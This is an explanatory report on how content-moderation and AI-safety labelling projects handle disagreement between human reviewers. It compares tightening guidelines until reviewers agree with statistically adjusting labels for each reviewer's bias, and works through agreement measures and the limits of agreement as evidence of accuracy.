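# Adjusting Content-Moderation Labels for Reviewer Bias Versus Enforcing Agreement Between Reviewers

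## Why do reviewers disagree, and what are the two ways to deal with it?

Content moderation means checking posts, comments and, more recently, the output of AI models against a set of rules, and acting on whatever breaks them. Much of it depends on people who read an item and give it a label such as "hateful", "unsafe" or "allowed". This report calls them reviewers, though the research literature calls them annotators, raters, coders or labellers. They follow a guideline, which is a written set of definitions and rules. Two reviewers who read the same post under the same guideline often give it different labels. A project can sharpen the guideline and retrain its reviewers until they agree, or it can let them differ, estimate how each reviewer leans, and correct for that statistically.

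How much a wrong label matters depends on how the label is used. In a 2020 account of its own reviewing, Facebook, now Meta, described three uses. The first is enforcement, where a mistake takes down a harmless post or leaves a harmful one up. The second is training a classifier, the software that sorts posts automatically, which wrong labels can make inaccurate. The third is estimating prevalence, the share of rule-breaking content in everything users see. The company sends reviewers a sample of that content and counts the violations, so reviewers' mistakes directly affect the estimate. AI developers now also use labels of "safe" and "unsafe" to train and test their models, as *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes.

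### Four sources of disagreement

Researchers have proposed many lists of reasons why reviewers disagree. Four reasons matter most here, and each is illustrated with tweets from Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023). *Why Don't You Do It Right?* studied a collection of tweets, each judged offensive or not by five crowd workers.

Reviewers sometimes disagree because one of them misclicked, wasn't paying attention, or guessed while tired. For example, one worker marked "In a singular voice, art across the world.." as offensive, a label that probably no one would defend on a second look.

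Even careful reviewers can disagree when a guideline's wording is unclear. One tweet repeats a headline about armed white bystanders facing George Floyd protesters, including the taunt "You Ain't Got No Guns". A guideline that bans "offensive language" doesn't settle whether the tweet is offensive or only reports something offensive. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists quotation among the recurring causes of dispute, along with counterspeech, meaning posts that push back against somebody else's abuse. The same problem arises with chatbots. In DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, Oesterling and colleagues found reviewers who marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The expert labels counted such replies as safe, but the guideline didn't cover them.

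Reviewers can also agree on what a post and the rule mean but have different thresholds for flagging. The tweet "2nd wave about to be a bitch" is a complaint about Covid-19. Some people find the swear word offensive wherever it appears, and others hardly notice it. A reviewer with a low threshold flags this tweet and anything worse, while one with a high threshold flags only worse tweets.

Reviewers also disagree because they hold different values, and applying the same level of strictness would not settle those disputes. For example, one tweet calls Black Lives Matter "a terrorist organization", which one reviewer might see as an attack on Black people and another as a political opinion. Expertise does not remove such differences. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that experts who judged the safety of AI in mental health disagreed because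 they worked from different normative frameworks. Demographics are only a rough guide to reviewers' values. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than broad demographic groups do, though it still treats demographics as a useful and much cheaper proxy.

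A linguist working with Sandri and colleagues sorted 2,574 disputed tweets by the source of the disagreement. About two thirds (1,699) were attributed to "subjectivity", which covers both thresholds and values. Another 503 were attributed to ambiguity, 360 to missing information and only 12 to sloppy work. These numbers are rough. The tweets were about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter, subjects on which people's values differ sharply. About 40% of the tweets fitted more than one category, and a second linguist who sorted 200 of them agreed only moderately with the first.

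Twelve tweets in 2,574 is surely too low as a general estimate of slips. The original project had screened out careless workers, and a linguist who infers the cause of a disagreement from the text will recognise a slip only when the label is absurd. A misclick on a tweet about Donald Trump, for example, looks exactly like a political difference. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study of four language tasks in which reviewers gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time, which suggests far more noise.

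Reviewers disagree for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training and quality control where reviewers have misunderstood the task or done it badly, clearer guidelines where the wording is ambiguous, and deliberation where values differ. They also warn that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, since whoever clarifies a vague rule usually has to choose between people's interpretations of it. Barbara Plank, in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), objects to the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold, and prefers "human label variation".

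### Refine the definition or adjust the labels

In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) contrasted two ways to handle disagreement between reviewers while building a dataset of 50,000 social media comments. They wrote that reviewers label hate speech inconsistently because definitions vary and because reviewers differ in knowledge, context and ideology. Earlier projects, they wrote, "refine their definition and measurement interest to try to maximize inter-coder reliability". Kennedy and colleagues instead estimated each reviewer's bias and adjusted the comments' final scores for it, which none of the five earlier hate-speech projects in their comparison had done. Bias here is a statistical term for a steady tendency to label differently from some reference point, and a reviewer can have this bias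 without being prejudiced.

*Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes how to refine the definition through repeated testing. The project writes a guideline, has several reviewers independently apply it to a representative sample, and measures their agreement. If agreement is too low, the project studies the disputed items, revises the guideline and tests again. Once agreement is high enough, a single reviewer can label each remaining item, which keeps labeling costs low. This method assumes that the guideline defines one correct label for every item, so when reviewers disagree on an item, at least one of them must be wrong.

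Enforcing agreement makes sense for some tasks. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), Leonardelli and colleagues give the example of marking words as nouns or verbs, where disputes mostly come from unclear guidelines and can usually be settled by discussion. They argue that offensive language is different because subjectivity is part of the task, so a project should not necessarily force full agreement. Kennedy and colleagues add that, in practice, reviewers often still disagree after intensive training with detailed criteria.

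A project can instead adjust the labels for each reviewer's bias, without aiming for agreement. Several reviewers label overlapping sets of items, a statistical model estimates each reviewer's tendency from the pattern of labels, and the project removes that tendency from the result. Kennedy and colleagues even write that removing bias "supersedes" agreement as a check on quality. That can be true only of disagreement that comes from a consistent tendency, because the model has to estimate a tendency before the project can remove it.

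### Measuring agreement

Both strategies need a way to measure how much reviewers differ. An invented example shows what the usual measures detect. Reviewers A and B each label the same 100 posts. A flags 30, and B flags 10, all of which are among A's 30.

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| A passes | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items that two reviewers label the same way. If reviewers A and B each review the same 100 posts, flag the same 10 and pass the same 70, they agree on 80%.

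Reviewers can agree often and still disagree about everything that matters. Artstein describes a search for a rare type of passage that made up about 200 of 19,000 words. Two people who each marked 200 entirely different words would still agree on 98% of the text. Kennedy and colleagues estimate that hate speech is about as rare, at 1% or less of online communication.

Cohen's kappa therefore subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

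$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If A and B labeled at random but kept their own flagging rates, they would both flag a post 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of the time and both pass it 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% of the time, so $P_e$ is 66%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.41. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Computational linguists conventionally ask for 0.8 and sometimes accept 0.67, so A and B are well below both thresholds.

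Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out step by step, works with disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ is 20%. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 200 (40 flags and 160 passes) differ, which is about 32%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 / 0.32, or about 0.38. Alpha's practical advantage is that it can handle any number of reviewers, missing labels and graded scales.

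The small gap between 0.41 and 0.38 comes from how the two measures treat reviewer bias. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), explain that kappa calculates chance agreement from each reviewer's own labelling rate. If one reviewer flags three times as often as the other, kappa takes that difference as given and expects less agreement by chance. Alpha pools the labels, so it counts the whole difference as disagreement.

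### What the coefficients leave out

The disagreements in the table could come simply from where A and B draw the line, even though a kappa of 0.41 suggests that they see the posts very differently. If both rank all 100 posts in the same order, from mildest to worst, but A flags the worst 30 and B flags only the worst 10, they disagree on the 20 posts in between. Since A flags 20 more posts than B, they must disagree on at least 20, so 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.41 are the highest scores that two reviewers with these flagging rates can reach.

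A second pair, C and D, flag 20 posts each but have only 10 in common. They too agree on 80 posts, and their pooled labels again contain 40 flags and 160 passes, so alpha is again 0.38. But C and D are equally strict, and each flags 10 posts that the other passes, as might happen if both were careless.

A and B disagree systematically, while C and D would disagree randomly if they were careless. Krippendorff's 2008 paper, *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data*, draws this distinction, notes that most reliability measures do not separate the two, and proposes additional measures that do. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a post by Google data scientists on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, gives the simplest formal model, in which each rating is the sum of the item's true score, the reviewer's consistent bias and random noise. Averaging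 more ratings reduces the noise but does not remove a bias that most of the reviewers share.

Systematic error also does more damage when the labels train a classifier. Reidsma and Carletta showed this in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) by simulating 3,000 items with known correct labels. They corrupted the labels in different ways, trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the rest. Random errors had little effect on the network, which scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated reviewers overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its test scores then overstated its real performance, because the test labels had the same bias. Where the features were only weakly related to the correct label, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8. The simulation covers one simple kind of bias, but it shows that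 a project cannot accept or reject its labels based on a single coefficient.

Reliability is the consistency of measurements made under similar conditions, while validity is the extent to which labels capture what they are meant to measure. The Google post gives the example of a bathroom scale that reads five pounds too heavy every morning, which is reliable but wrong. Agreement coefficients measure only reliability. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity, but point out that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) adds that an oversimplified guideline can produce high agreement, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material.

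### What to do with A and B

A project that refines its definition would start with the 20 posts that A flagged and B passed. Perhaps most of them contain swearing aimed at nobody in particular. The project could then write a rule about such swearing, train both reviewers on it and test them on fresh posts. If the rule is to flag it, B's labels move towards A's and about 30% of posts are judged to break the rules. If the rule is to pass it, A's labels move towards B's and the figure falls to about 10%. Kappa could reach 1 either way, so it would not show which rule was better, although one removes three times as many posts as the other. This approach also depends on the 20 posts sharing a feature that a guideline can describe. If they are merely milder than the 10 that both reviewers flagged, the project can add worked examples near the line, but it may struggle to write a rule that both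 reviewers will apply in the same way.

A project that adjusts the labels would let A and B keep their different standards and use the difference. B flags rarely, so a flag from B is strong evidence that a post is bad. A passes only mild posts, so a pass from A is strong evidence that a post is harmless. Together they sort the posts into three levels: 10 that both flag, 20 that only A flags and 70 that neither flags. Two reviewers who always agreed would have sorted them into only two levels with the same yes-or-no question. Three levels are enough for a researcher who wants to rank posts by how hateful they are, but a moderator still has to decide whether the middle 20 stay up.

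The adjustment also depends on the reviewers disagreeing because their thresholds differ, and the table is not enough to confirm that. The table would look the same if all 20 disputed posts insulted one religious group and B did not consider insults to that group hateful. A model based on a difference in threshold would then treat B as lenient in general and wrongly discount B's passes on every other subject. Somebody has to read the posts, or collect many more labels, to tell the two cases apart.

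Even if different thresholds explain all of the disagreement, the 100 posts do not show whether A is too strict or B too lenient. Any correction needs a reference point from outside the table, such as a set of posts with trusted labels or the average of a larger pool of reviewers. Whoever chooses that reference point decides how strict the rule is, just as someone revising the guideline would.

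## What does a more precise definition achieve?

To get reviewers to agree, a project usually has to test and rewrite its guideline several times and retrain the reviewers on each new version. This continues until agreement passes a threshold such as 0.8, or the project runs out of time or money.

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and other abuse. The creators of 71 datasets, just over half, adopted an existing definition. Another 41 datasets used a definition their creators wrote, and 23 had no definition.

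Disagreements between reviewers show which parts of a guideline need changing. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a benchmark of posts from the social network Bluesky. Two reviewers disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample. They resolved 21 through discussion, which led to clearer wording, and a third reviewer decided the other 10. Using the new wording, the two reviewers then disagreed on 163 posts that Bluesky had moderated and 120 from a "near-moderated" set. Most disputes were about rudeness, intolerance and threats. These posts were harder, so the numbers don't show that the new wording failed. But a random sample contains few borderline posts, so refining a guideline on one may do little to clarify the difficult categories.

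Agreement can also rise substantially and still be low. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes training three reviewers to spot enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated part. Over three practice sets, alpha rose from 0.018 to 0.454, still well short of 0.67. The sharpest rise came after the researchers restricted the task to unstated content about immigration or Covid-19, which the earlier guideline had only loosely suggested, so part of the gain probably came from asking a narrower question. One reviewer's labels also got worse towards the end of each set, apparently from fatigue, which rewriting the guideline would not have fixed. The researchers left that person out of the final round.

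Labeling a fresh sample of posts would show whether reviewers can apply a more precise definition to new cases. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate-speech dataset in three languages, asked reviewers to mark the words that made a post hateful. Agreement started at 61–80% and rose after the reviewers had extra guidance sessions and labeled the dataset again. Relabeling the same posts is a weak test of the guideline, because reviewers who have just discussed a post may remember the answer.

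Few dataset creators document this cycle. Wang and colleagues found that 24 of the 135 datasets involved meetings to discuss labels, and the creators of only 10 explicitly mentioned refining the guideline afterwards. The creators of about half the datasets described their quality checks unclearly or not at all, though some may have done more than they reported. One reason to do less is that each change to a guideline can force a project to label its earlier items again, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) points out.

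### Making a vague rule precise

Suppose a guideline consists of the sentence "Remove hateful posts". *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five things that a definition of hate speech should settle or deliberately leave open. The table applies that list to this guideline.

| What to settle | Choice made here | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups count | Race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability | Abuse of a football club's fans falls outside the rule |
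| Whether dominant groups count | Yes, on the same terms | A call for violence against men counts, as one against women does |
| Whether the speaker matters | Yes, if members of a group are reclaiming a slur | The same word can stay or go |
| What ties the abuse to the group | The group's name, a slur or a stereotype | "They should lock you up!" stays, but goes if a slur follows |
| How serious the effect must be | Threats, or calls for violence, hatred or discrimination | A jibe about women's taste in shoes stays |

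The rule now reads: "Remove a post that threatens people, or calls for violence, hatred or discrimination against them, because of their race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability. The post must name the group or use a slur or stereotype about it. Leave up posts in which members of a group reclaim a slur." Two reviewers who disagreed about the jibe can now use the rule to settle their disagreement.

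The choice in each row could be reversed and the rule would be just as precise. For instance, Belgian law treats language as a basis for a protected group, but Dutch law does not. Projects often leave such choices open unintentionally. None of the 20 English datasets that Khurana and colleagues compared had a definition that took the speaker into account.

The longer rule still sets no threshold for how violent a call for violence has to be, so "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both qualify. It also leaves unclear how to label the hashtag #BanIslam, which one reviewer might read as an attack on a religion and another as an attack on Muslims. Khurana and colleagues accept that people will always differ on where to draw the line, but hope that a clear definition can limit disagreement to borderline cases.

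### Short definitions and long guidelines

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran the best direct test of whether detailed instructions produce agreement, reported in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They recruited 60 crowd workers in the UK and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in the same order. The posts came from an older dataset in which three reviewers had labelled each one. Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which those reviewers had split two to one, 100 that the majority had called hateful and 100 that it had not.

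One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group judged whether the post met the criteria for hate speech and could open a detailed guideline through a link. The control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition, which said a post was hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group or its members for belonging to it.

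| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guideline | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two reviewers. The 74% agreement is only about 7 percentage points above what chance alone would have produced, which can be calculated from the two figures in that row as about 67%. The detailed guideline cut the disagreement between pairs of reviewers from about 26% to 6%, and the difference in kappa was statistically significant. The short definition had no measurable effect. Reviewers who had it tended to disagree about the same posts as those who gave their own opinion, which suggests that they relied on their own views.

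A kappa of 0.78 is impressive for posts that Röttger and colleagues had picked because people disagreed about them. For the same reason, the kappas of 0.20 and 0.15 are lower than a project should expect on ordinary posts. The comparison with the control is imperfect because the prompt for the detailed guideline had an extra sentence, which said that the researchers wanted objective judgments and asked reviewers to disregard their feelings. That sentence seems unlikely to explain a gap of 0.63, but it may have contributed. Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong, and the experiment didn't test whether the guideline's definition was right.

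An earlier German experiment also found that a short definition did not make reviewers more consistent. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 20 tweets about the refugee crisis to 56 people. Twenty-five people, chosen at random, saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated its offensiveness from 1 to 6. Across the groups and questions, alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the definition did not reliably raise it. When the researchers labelled 541 tweets themselves, their alpha was only somewhat higher, at 0.38.

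The definition nearly doubled the share of tweets that people wanted to ban, without making reviewers much more consistent. Those who saw it would have banned 32.6% of the tweets, against 17.6% in the other group. They gave the same answer to the hate-speech question and the ban question in all but 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues infer that people partly aligned their opinions with the definition. A simpler explanation may be that the definition was a prohibition, beginning "You may not", so anyone who decided that a tweet fitted it had more or less been told to ban it.

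The two groups largely agreed on which tweets were worse. The share of people in one group who called a tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 with the share in the other. Based on their results, Ross and colleagues planned a new guideline with clear-cut criteria, which supports enforcing agreement between reviewers. They also suggested collecting several labels per tweet and predicting a degree of hatefulness instead of a yes or no, which supports adjusting labels for reviewer bias.

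### Prescriptive and descriptive labelling

Röttger and colleagues ran their experiment to illustrate the distinction between prescriptive and descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, the project writes down one view of what counts as hateful, and reviewers apply it even if they disagree. In descriptive labelling, the project surveys reviewers for their own views. A company training a classifier to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying whether women and men see different posts as hateful needs descriptive ones.

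A low kappa means different things in the two cases. Under a prescriptive guideline, it means that reviewers made mistakes or the guideline has gaps, either of which needs fixing. In a descriptive project, it may only reflect people's different views, but carelessness may also go unnoticed because there is no agreed answer to check labels against. Röttger and colleagues mainly criticize projects that choose neither approach. If reviewers get a vague definition and no instruction about their own opinions, their labels neither follow any rule consistently nor provide a proper survey of beliefs.

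Descriptive labelling and bias adjustment both let reviewers differ, but they have different purposes. Kennedy and colleagues, who adjusted their hate-speech scores for reviewer bias, estimated the differences between reviewers in order to remove them. They wanted one score per comment, just as prescriptive labelling is meant to produce one label per post. Removing the differences would defeat the purpose of a descriptive project, which is to record them.

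Even with a detailed guideline, a varied group of reviewers seems safer, because a rule about stereotypes is of little use to a reviewer who doesn't recognise the stereotype. Röttger and colleagues recommend such a group for prescriptive work, since every guideline has gaps and reviewers fill them with their own judgment. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, argues roughly that a project with a precise codebook can hire people who don't share the experiences of those the posts attack. Khurana and colleagues disagree, because members of a targeted group are more likely to notice a subtle attack.

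### The argument for a common rule

The case for refining a guideline rests on both better agreement scores and what a platform owes the people whose posts it judges. The argument has four premises.

The first premise is that a platform should treat similar posts the same way. The 20 posts that reviewers A and B disagreed on in the earlier example would stay up or come down depending on which reviewer happened to open them, and the people who wrote them could reasonably object that the outcome was decided by chance.

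One objection is that somebody has to decide which posts are alike. A rule that protects men and women on the same terms and a rule that protects only groups with less power are both consistent. Another objection is that a correction can also make outcomes depend less on which reviewer sees a post, though it needs several labels per post to do so. If only A has seen a post and flagged it, no adjustment can determine whether it is one of the 10 that B would flag too or one of the 20 that B would pass. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) raises a broader objection. It argues for governing speech by proportionality and probability, and against treating each post as a claim that overrides other interests. A platform that handles posts in bulk will get some wrong under any rule, and two reviewers who apply that rule identically can still make the worse kind of mistake. On this view, the platform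 should decide which mistakes it would rather risk.

A platform also owes users a reason for its moderation decisions. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compare moderation with law, where a sound decision comes with a justification that ties it to a rule. A platform could give a user that kind of justification by saying, "Your post dehumanised a religious group, and our code prohibits that." A score of 0.7, adjusted for a lenient reviewer, doesn't tie the decision to a rule, even if the score is accurate.

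Facebook has had trouble meeting this standard. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions, overturned its removal of a post with a quotation attributed to Joseph Goebbels. The Board found that the policy lacked clear examples of "praise" and "support" for dangerous people, and that Facebook did not seem to have told the user which rule the post broke. Facebook added definitions and examples of both terms in June 2021, but the Board still found, in a later case about news reports on the Taliban, that an unclear definition of praise seemed to leave both reviewers and users uncertain.

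Reviewers may agree on a label for different reasons. Ruggeri and colleagues asked two reviewers to read 200 sentences from news articles and pick which of 12 guideline criteria applied to each. The researchers then converted those choices into a label of "subjective" or "objective". The reviewers chose different criteria for 115 sentences, but 66 of those still received the same label. If the project had recorded only labels, all 66 would have counted as agreement. On a platform, the stated reason for removing a post could then depend on the reviewer even when the decision to remove it did not. Recording the criteria reveals these differences but takes longer. Reviewers who did so took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for a pair who gave only labels.

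The third premise is that an appeal needs a rule, because a user contesting a removal has to be able to argue that the post did not break the rule or that the rule is bad. Röttger and colleagues similarly argue that a written guideline for a dataset lets outsiders see the belief behind the labels and dispute it. But this works only if outsiders can read the guideline. In March 2021 a whistleblower had to leak the 300 pages of instructions that Facebook's moderators were using. A secret rule may make reviewers consistent, but it gives users little basis for an appeal. A platform could also hear appeals without a detailed rule, by showing the post to a larger panel. That would correct one reviewer's unusual judgment, but the user still wouldn't know whether the next post would be allowed.

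Reviewers face the same difficulty, since they can't use a statistical correction to decide the next post (the fourth premise). Knowing that they are lenient doesn't help B identify the posts they should have flagged. I expect guidelines appeal in practice mostly because they help reviewers make these decisions.

However, guidelines don't settle every case either. Röttger and colleagues concede that a project can only approximate a guideline that covers every possible post, and Khurana and colleagues note that even courts struggle to apply hate-speech laws predictably. A project could also turn a correction into guidance by giving reviewers examples of posts near the chosen threshold on the adjusted scale. The premise matters only to people who still have posts to decide. A researcher estimating how much hate speech a platform carries needs an accurate total, and can correct the labels after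 the reviewers have finished.

Splitting a rule into features can also change the verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues invented four rules, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. For each rule, 20 people marked which of three features, such as high sugar content in a meal, were present in each of 2,000 items, without seeing the rule. Another 20 saw the rule and said whether each item broke it. Any one feature was enough to break the rule, so the two methods should have given the same result, but people found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. A platform that replaces "is this abusive?" with a checklist may therefore end up with a stricter rule than its reviewers would apply if asked for a verdict, though the effect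 was fairly small for comments, the case closest to moderation.

### Working out which rule each reviewer follows

Refining a definition works best on disputes caused by unclear wording, so a project needs to identify those disputes. Asking reviewers to explain every label is slow, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. In May 2026, Oesterling and colleagues proposed Annotator Policy Models, which infer each reviewer's working rule from the labels alone.

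The method starts with a list of concepts that might matter to safety. Oesterling and colleagues had the AI model GPT-4o extract words and phrases from BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot exchanges, then merged near-duplicates until 483 concepts remained. Software marks which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average. These marks record only what a text mentions, such as a weapon, and leave open whether the mention is harmful. A simple model then learns which concepts lead a particular reviewer to answer "unsafe". One version gives each concept a weight:

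$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j c_j\Big), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if concept $j$ occurs in the text and 0 otherwise, $w_j$ is its weight for this reviewer, $b$ is a starting value, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Because no weight can be negative, a concept can only make a text look less safe. The other version produces a list of rules, such as "unsafe if the text mentions a weapon and gives instructions, or if it names an illegal drug". Since every reviewer's model draws on the same set of concepts, a project can compare two reviewers by listing the concepts or rules that appear in only one of their models.

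Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five AI models acting as reviewers. The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 80%, but the detailed results are more mixed. The weighted version predicted between 73% and 82% of each AI reviewer's labels on BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, and between 74% and 79% on a second dataset, WildGuardMix. The rule lists had similar accuracy but caught only 47–78% of the texts that a reviewer had flagged on BeaverTails and 48–62% on WildGuardMix, so they describe the reviewers' rules incompletely.

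The method did better at recovering a difference that the researchers had planted. They instructed GPT-4o to label texts while playing two reviewers, "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The concepts that appeared only in Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those that appeared only in Bob's all concerned weapons. In another test, GPT-4o made small edits to flagged texts to remove what the policy model had identified as the problem. The AI reviewer's new label matched the policy model's prediction for most of the edited texts. However, some edits only added a disclaimer that the content was fictional, which is a poor test of whether the model had found the real reason.

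Oesterling and colleagues then compared the rules of each of the 123 people who had rated the chatbot conversations in DICES with rules learned from the expert labels. Some people had misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which the instructions didn't clearly cover. The researchers also compared demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older reviewers were more likely to accept it.

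The models made these patterns easier to find, but people still had to decide what each pattern meant. Suppose a reviewer flags every reply in which the chatbot changes the subject. The model would infer the same rule whether the reviewer thinks the guideline requires a refusal or knows that it doesn't and disagrees. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what reviewers disagree about but not why. A project team could learn more about the reason by clarifying the guideline and checking whether the reviewer's labels change. The researchers did not test whether rewriting a policy in light of these models makes reviewers agree more often, which they leave to future work.

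## Can reviewers agree and still be wrong?

Two reviewers who pass every post will agree 100% of the time. If 1% of the posts are hateful, both reviewers are right about 99% of posts but miss every hateful one. A supervisor would soon notice this, but less obvious shared mistakes can go undetected because an agreement score compares reviewers with each other and not with a correct label.

In *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) worked out what agreement between reviewers can show about their accuracy, the share of items they label correctly. They wrote for social scientists who have assistants sort speeches or news stories into categories. They write that researchers usually stop refining once agreement reaches about 70–80% and ignore the remaining disagreement. They recommend that researchers keep refining and retraining, and object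 only to ignoring the remaining disagreement, because no threshold short of near-perfect agreement makes that safe.

### How agreement caps accuracy

Suppose two reviewers agree on a share $a$ of the posts. At best, both are right about all of those. On the remaining posts they gave different labels, so at most one of them can be right about each. If $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are their accuracies, then

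$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \le 2a + (1 - a) = 1 + a$$

and their average accuracy can be at most $(1 + a)/2$.

Reviewers A and B from the earlier example agree on 80 of 100 posts. With yes-or-no labels, exactly one of them is right about each of the other 20. Their average accuracy is therefore 90% if every label they share is correct, and $(1 - a)/2$, or 10%, if every shared label is wrong. The agreement score does not guarantee that the shared labels are correct. Higher agreement widens the range of possible accuracy, and at 100% agreement the average could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

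Reviewers are unlikely to be wrong about nearly everything, but ordinary errors are enough to distort an estimate of how common a category is. In an example from Grimmer and colleagues, 70% of documents truly belong to a category. One reviewer is 80% accurate and the other 90%, whether or not the document belongs. The first reviewer puts 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of documents in the category, and the second puts 66% there. Their average, 64%, is six points too low. Hiring more reviewers like these would not help, because each misses more documents that belong than they wrongly add.

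Errors of this kind pull an estimate towards 50%, so they make rare content look more common than it is. If 1% of posts are hateful and a reviewer is 90% accurate on both hateful and harmless posts, the reviewer will flag 10.8% of all posts. Real reviewers are probably more accurate than that on harmless posts, but even a small error rate matters when almost every post is harmless.

### Narrowing the range

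A project that knew each reviewer's error rates could use them to calculate the true share from the labels. Projects rarely know these rates, so Grimmer and colleagues calculate the range of true shares that would fit the labels. The range narrows as they add assumptions. The two reviewers in their example agree on 70% of documents, so their average accuracy can be at most 85%.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Possible true share |
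|---|---|
| Each reviewer is at least 65% accurate in each category | 45–98% |
| Each reviewer is equally accurate in both categories | 64–97% |
| Average accuracy is at the 85% cap | 70–76% |
| Both reviewers' corrected figures must match | 70% |

The simple average of 64% sits at the very edge of the second range and outside the third.

Equal accuracy in both categories is a poor assumption for moderation, because a lenient reviewer misses many violations but seldom flags a harmless post. The assumptions also cannot all hold for A and B, who flagged 30% and 10% of posts, because B's accuracy would have to be 103%. In Grimmer and colleagues' tests of their method on simulated labels, the range contained the true share at least 96% of the time when accuracy was equal across categories and there were 1,000 or more documents. When accuracy was unequal, it did so only 65% of the time, even with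 10,000 documents.

Setting accuracy at the cap is optimistic because it assumes the two reviewers never make the same mistake. Suppose instead that both are 85% accurate, which leaves the average unchanged, and that they make exactly the same mistakes. Their agreement rises from 70% to 100%, and each puts 64% of documents in the category. The method then returns 64% as the only possible answer, which is still six points off.

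Grimmer and colleagues recognize this weakness and offer a way to relax the assumption. They apply it to news stories that students labelled for a 2013 book by Leslie McCall. Two students agreed on 88% of 121 stories. One put 12% of the stories in a category for stories about inequality, and the other put 11% there. If the students' average accuracy is at the cap, the true share is between 7% and 12%. If their average accuracy could be as low as 70%, the range widens to 0–16%. Accounting for sampling error, with accuracy still at the cap, gives a range of 0–19%. So although 88% agreement would be high for most projects, it doesn't rule out the possibility that almost none of the stories were about inequality.

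Reviewers can make the same mistakes if they all lack the same piece of knowledge. They don't have to be "intentionally coordinating to undermine our project", which is the paper's most pessimistic case.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

The best-known example is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which found that features of African American English were correlated with toxic labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was written in that dialect or by someone who identified as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found a racial disparity in all five.

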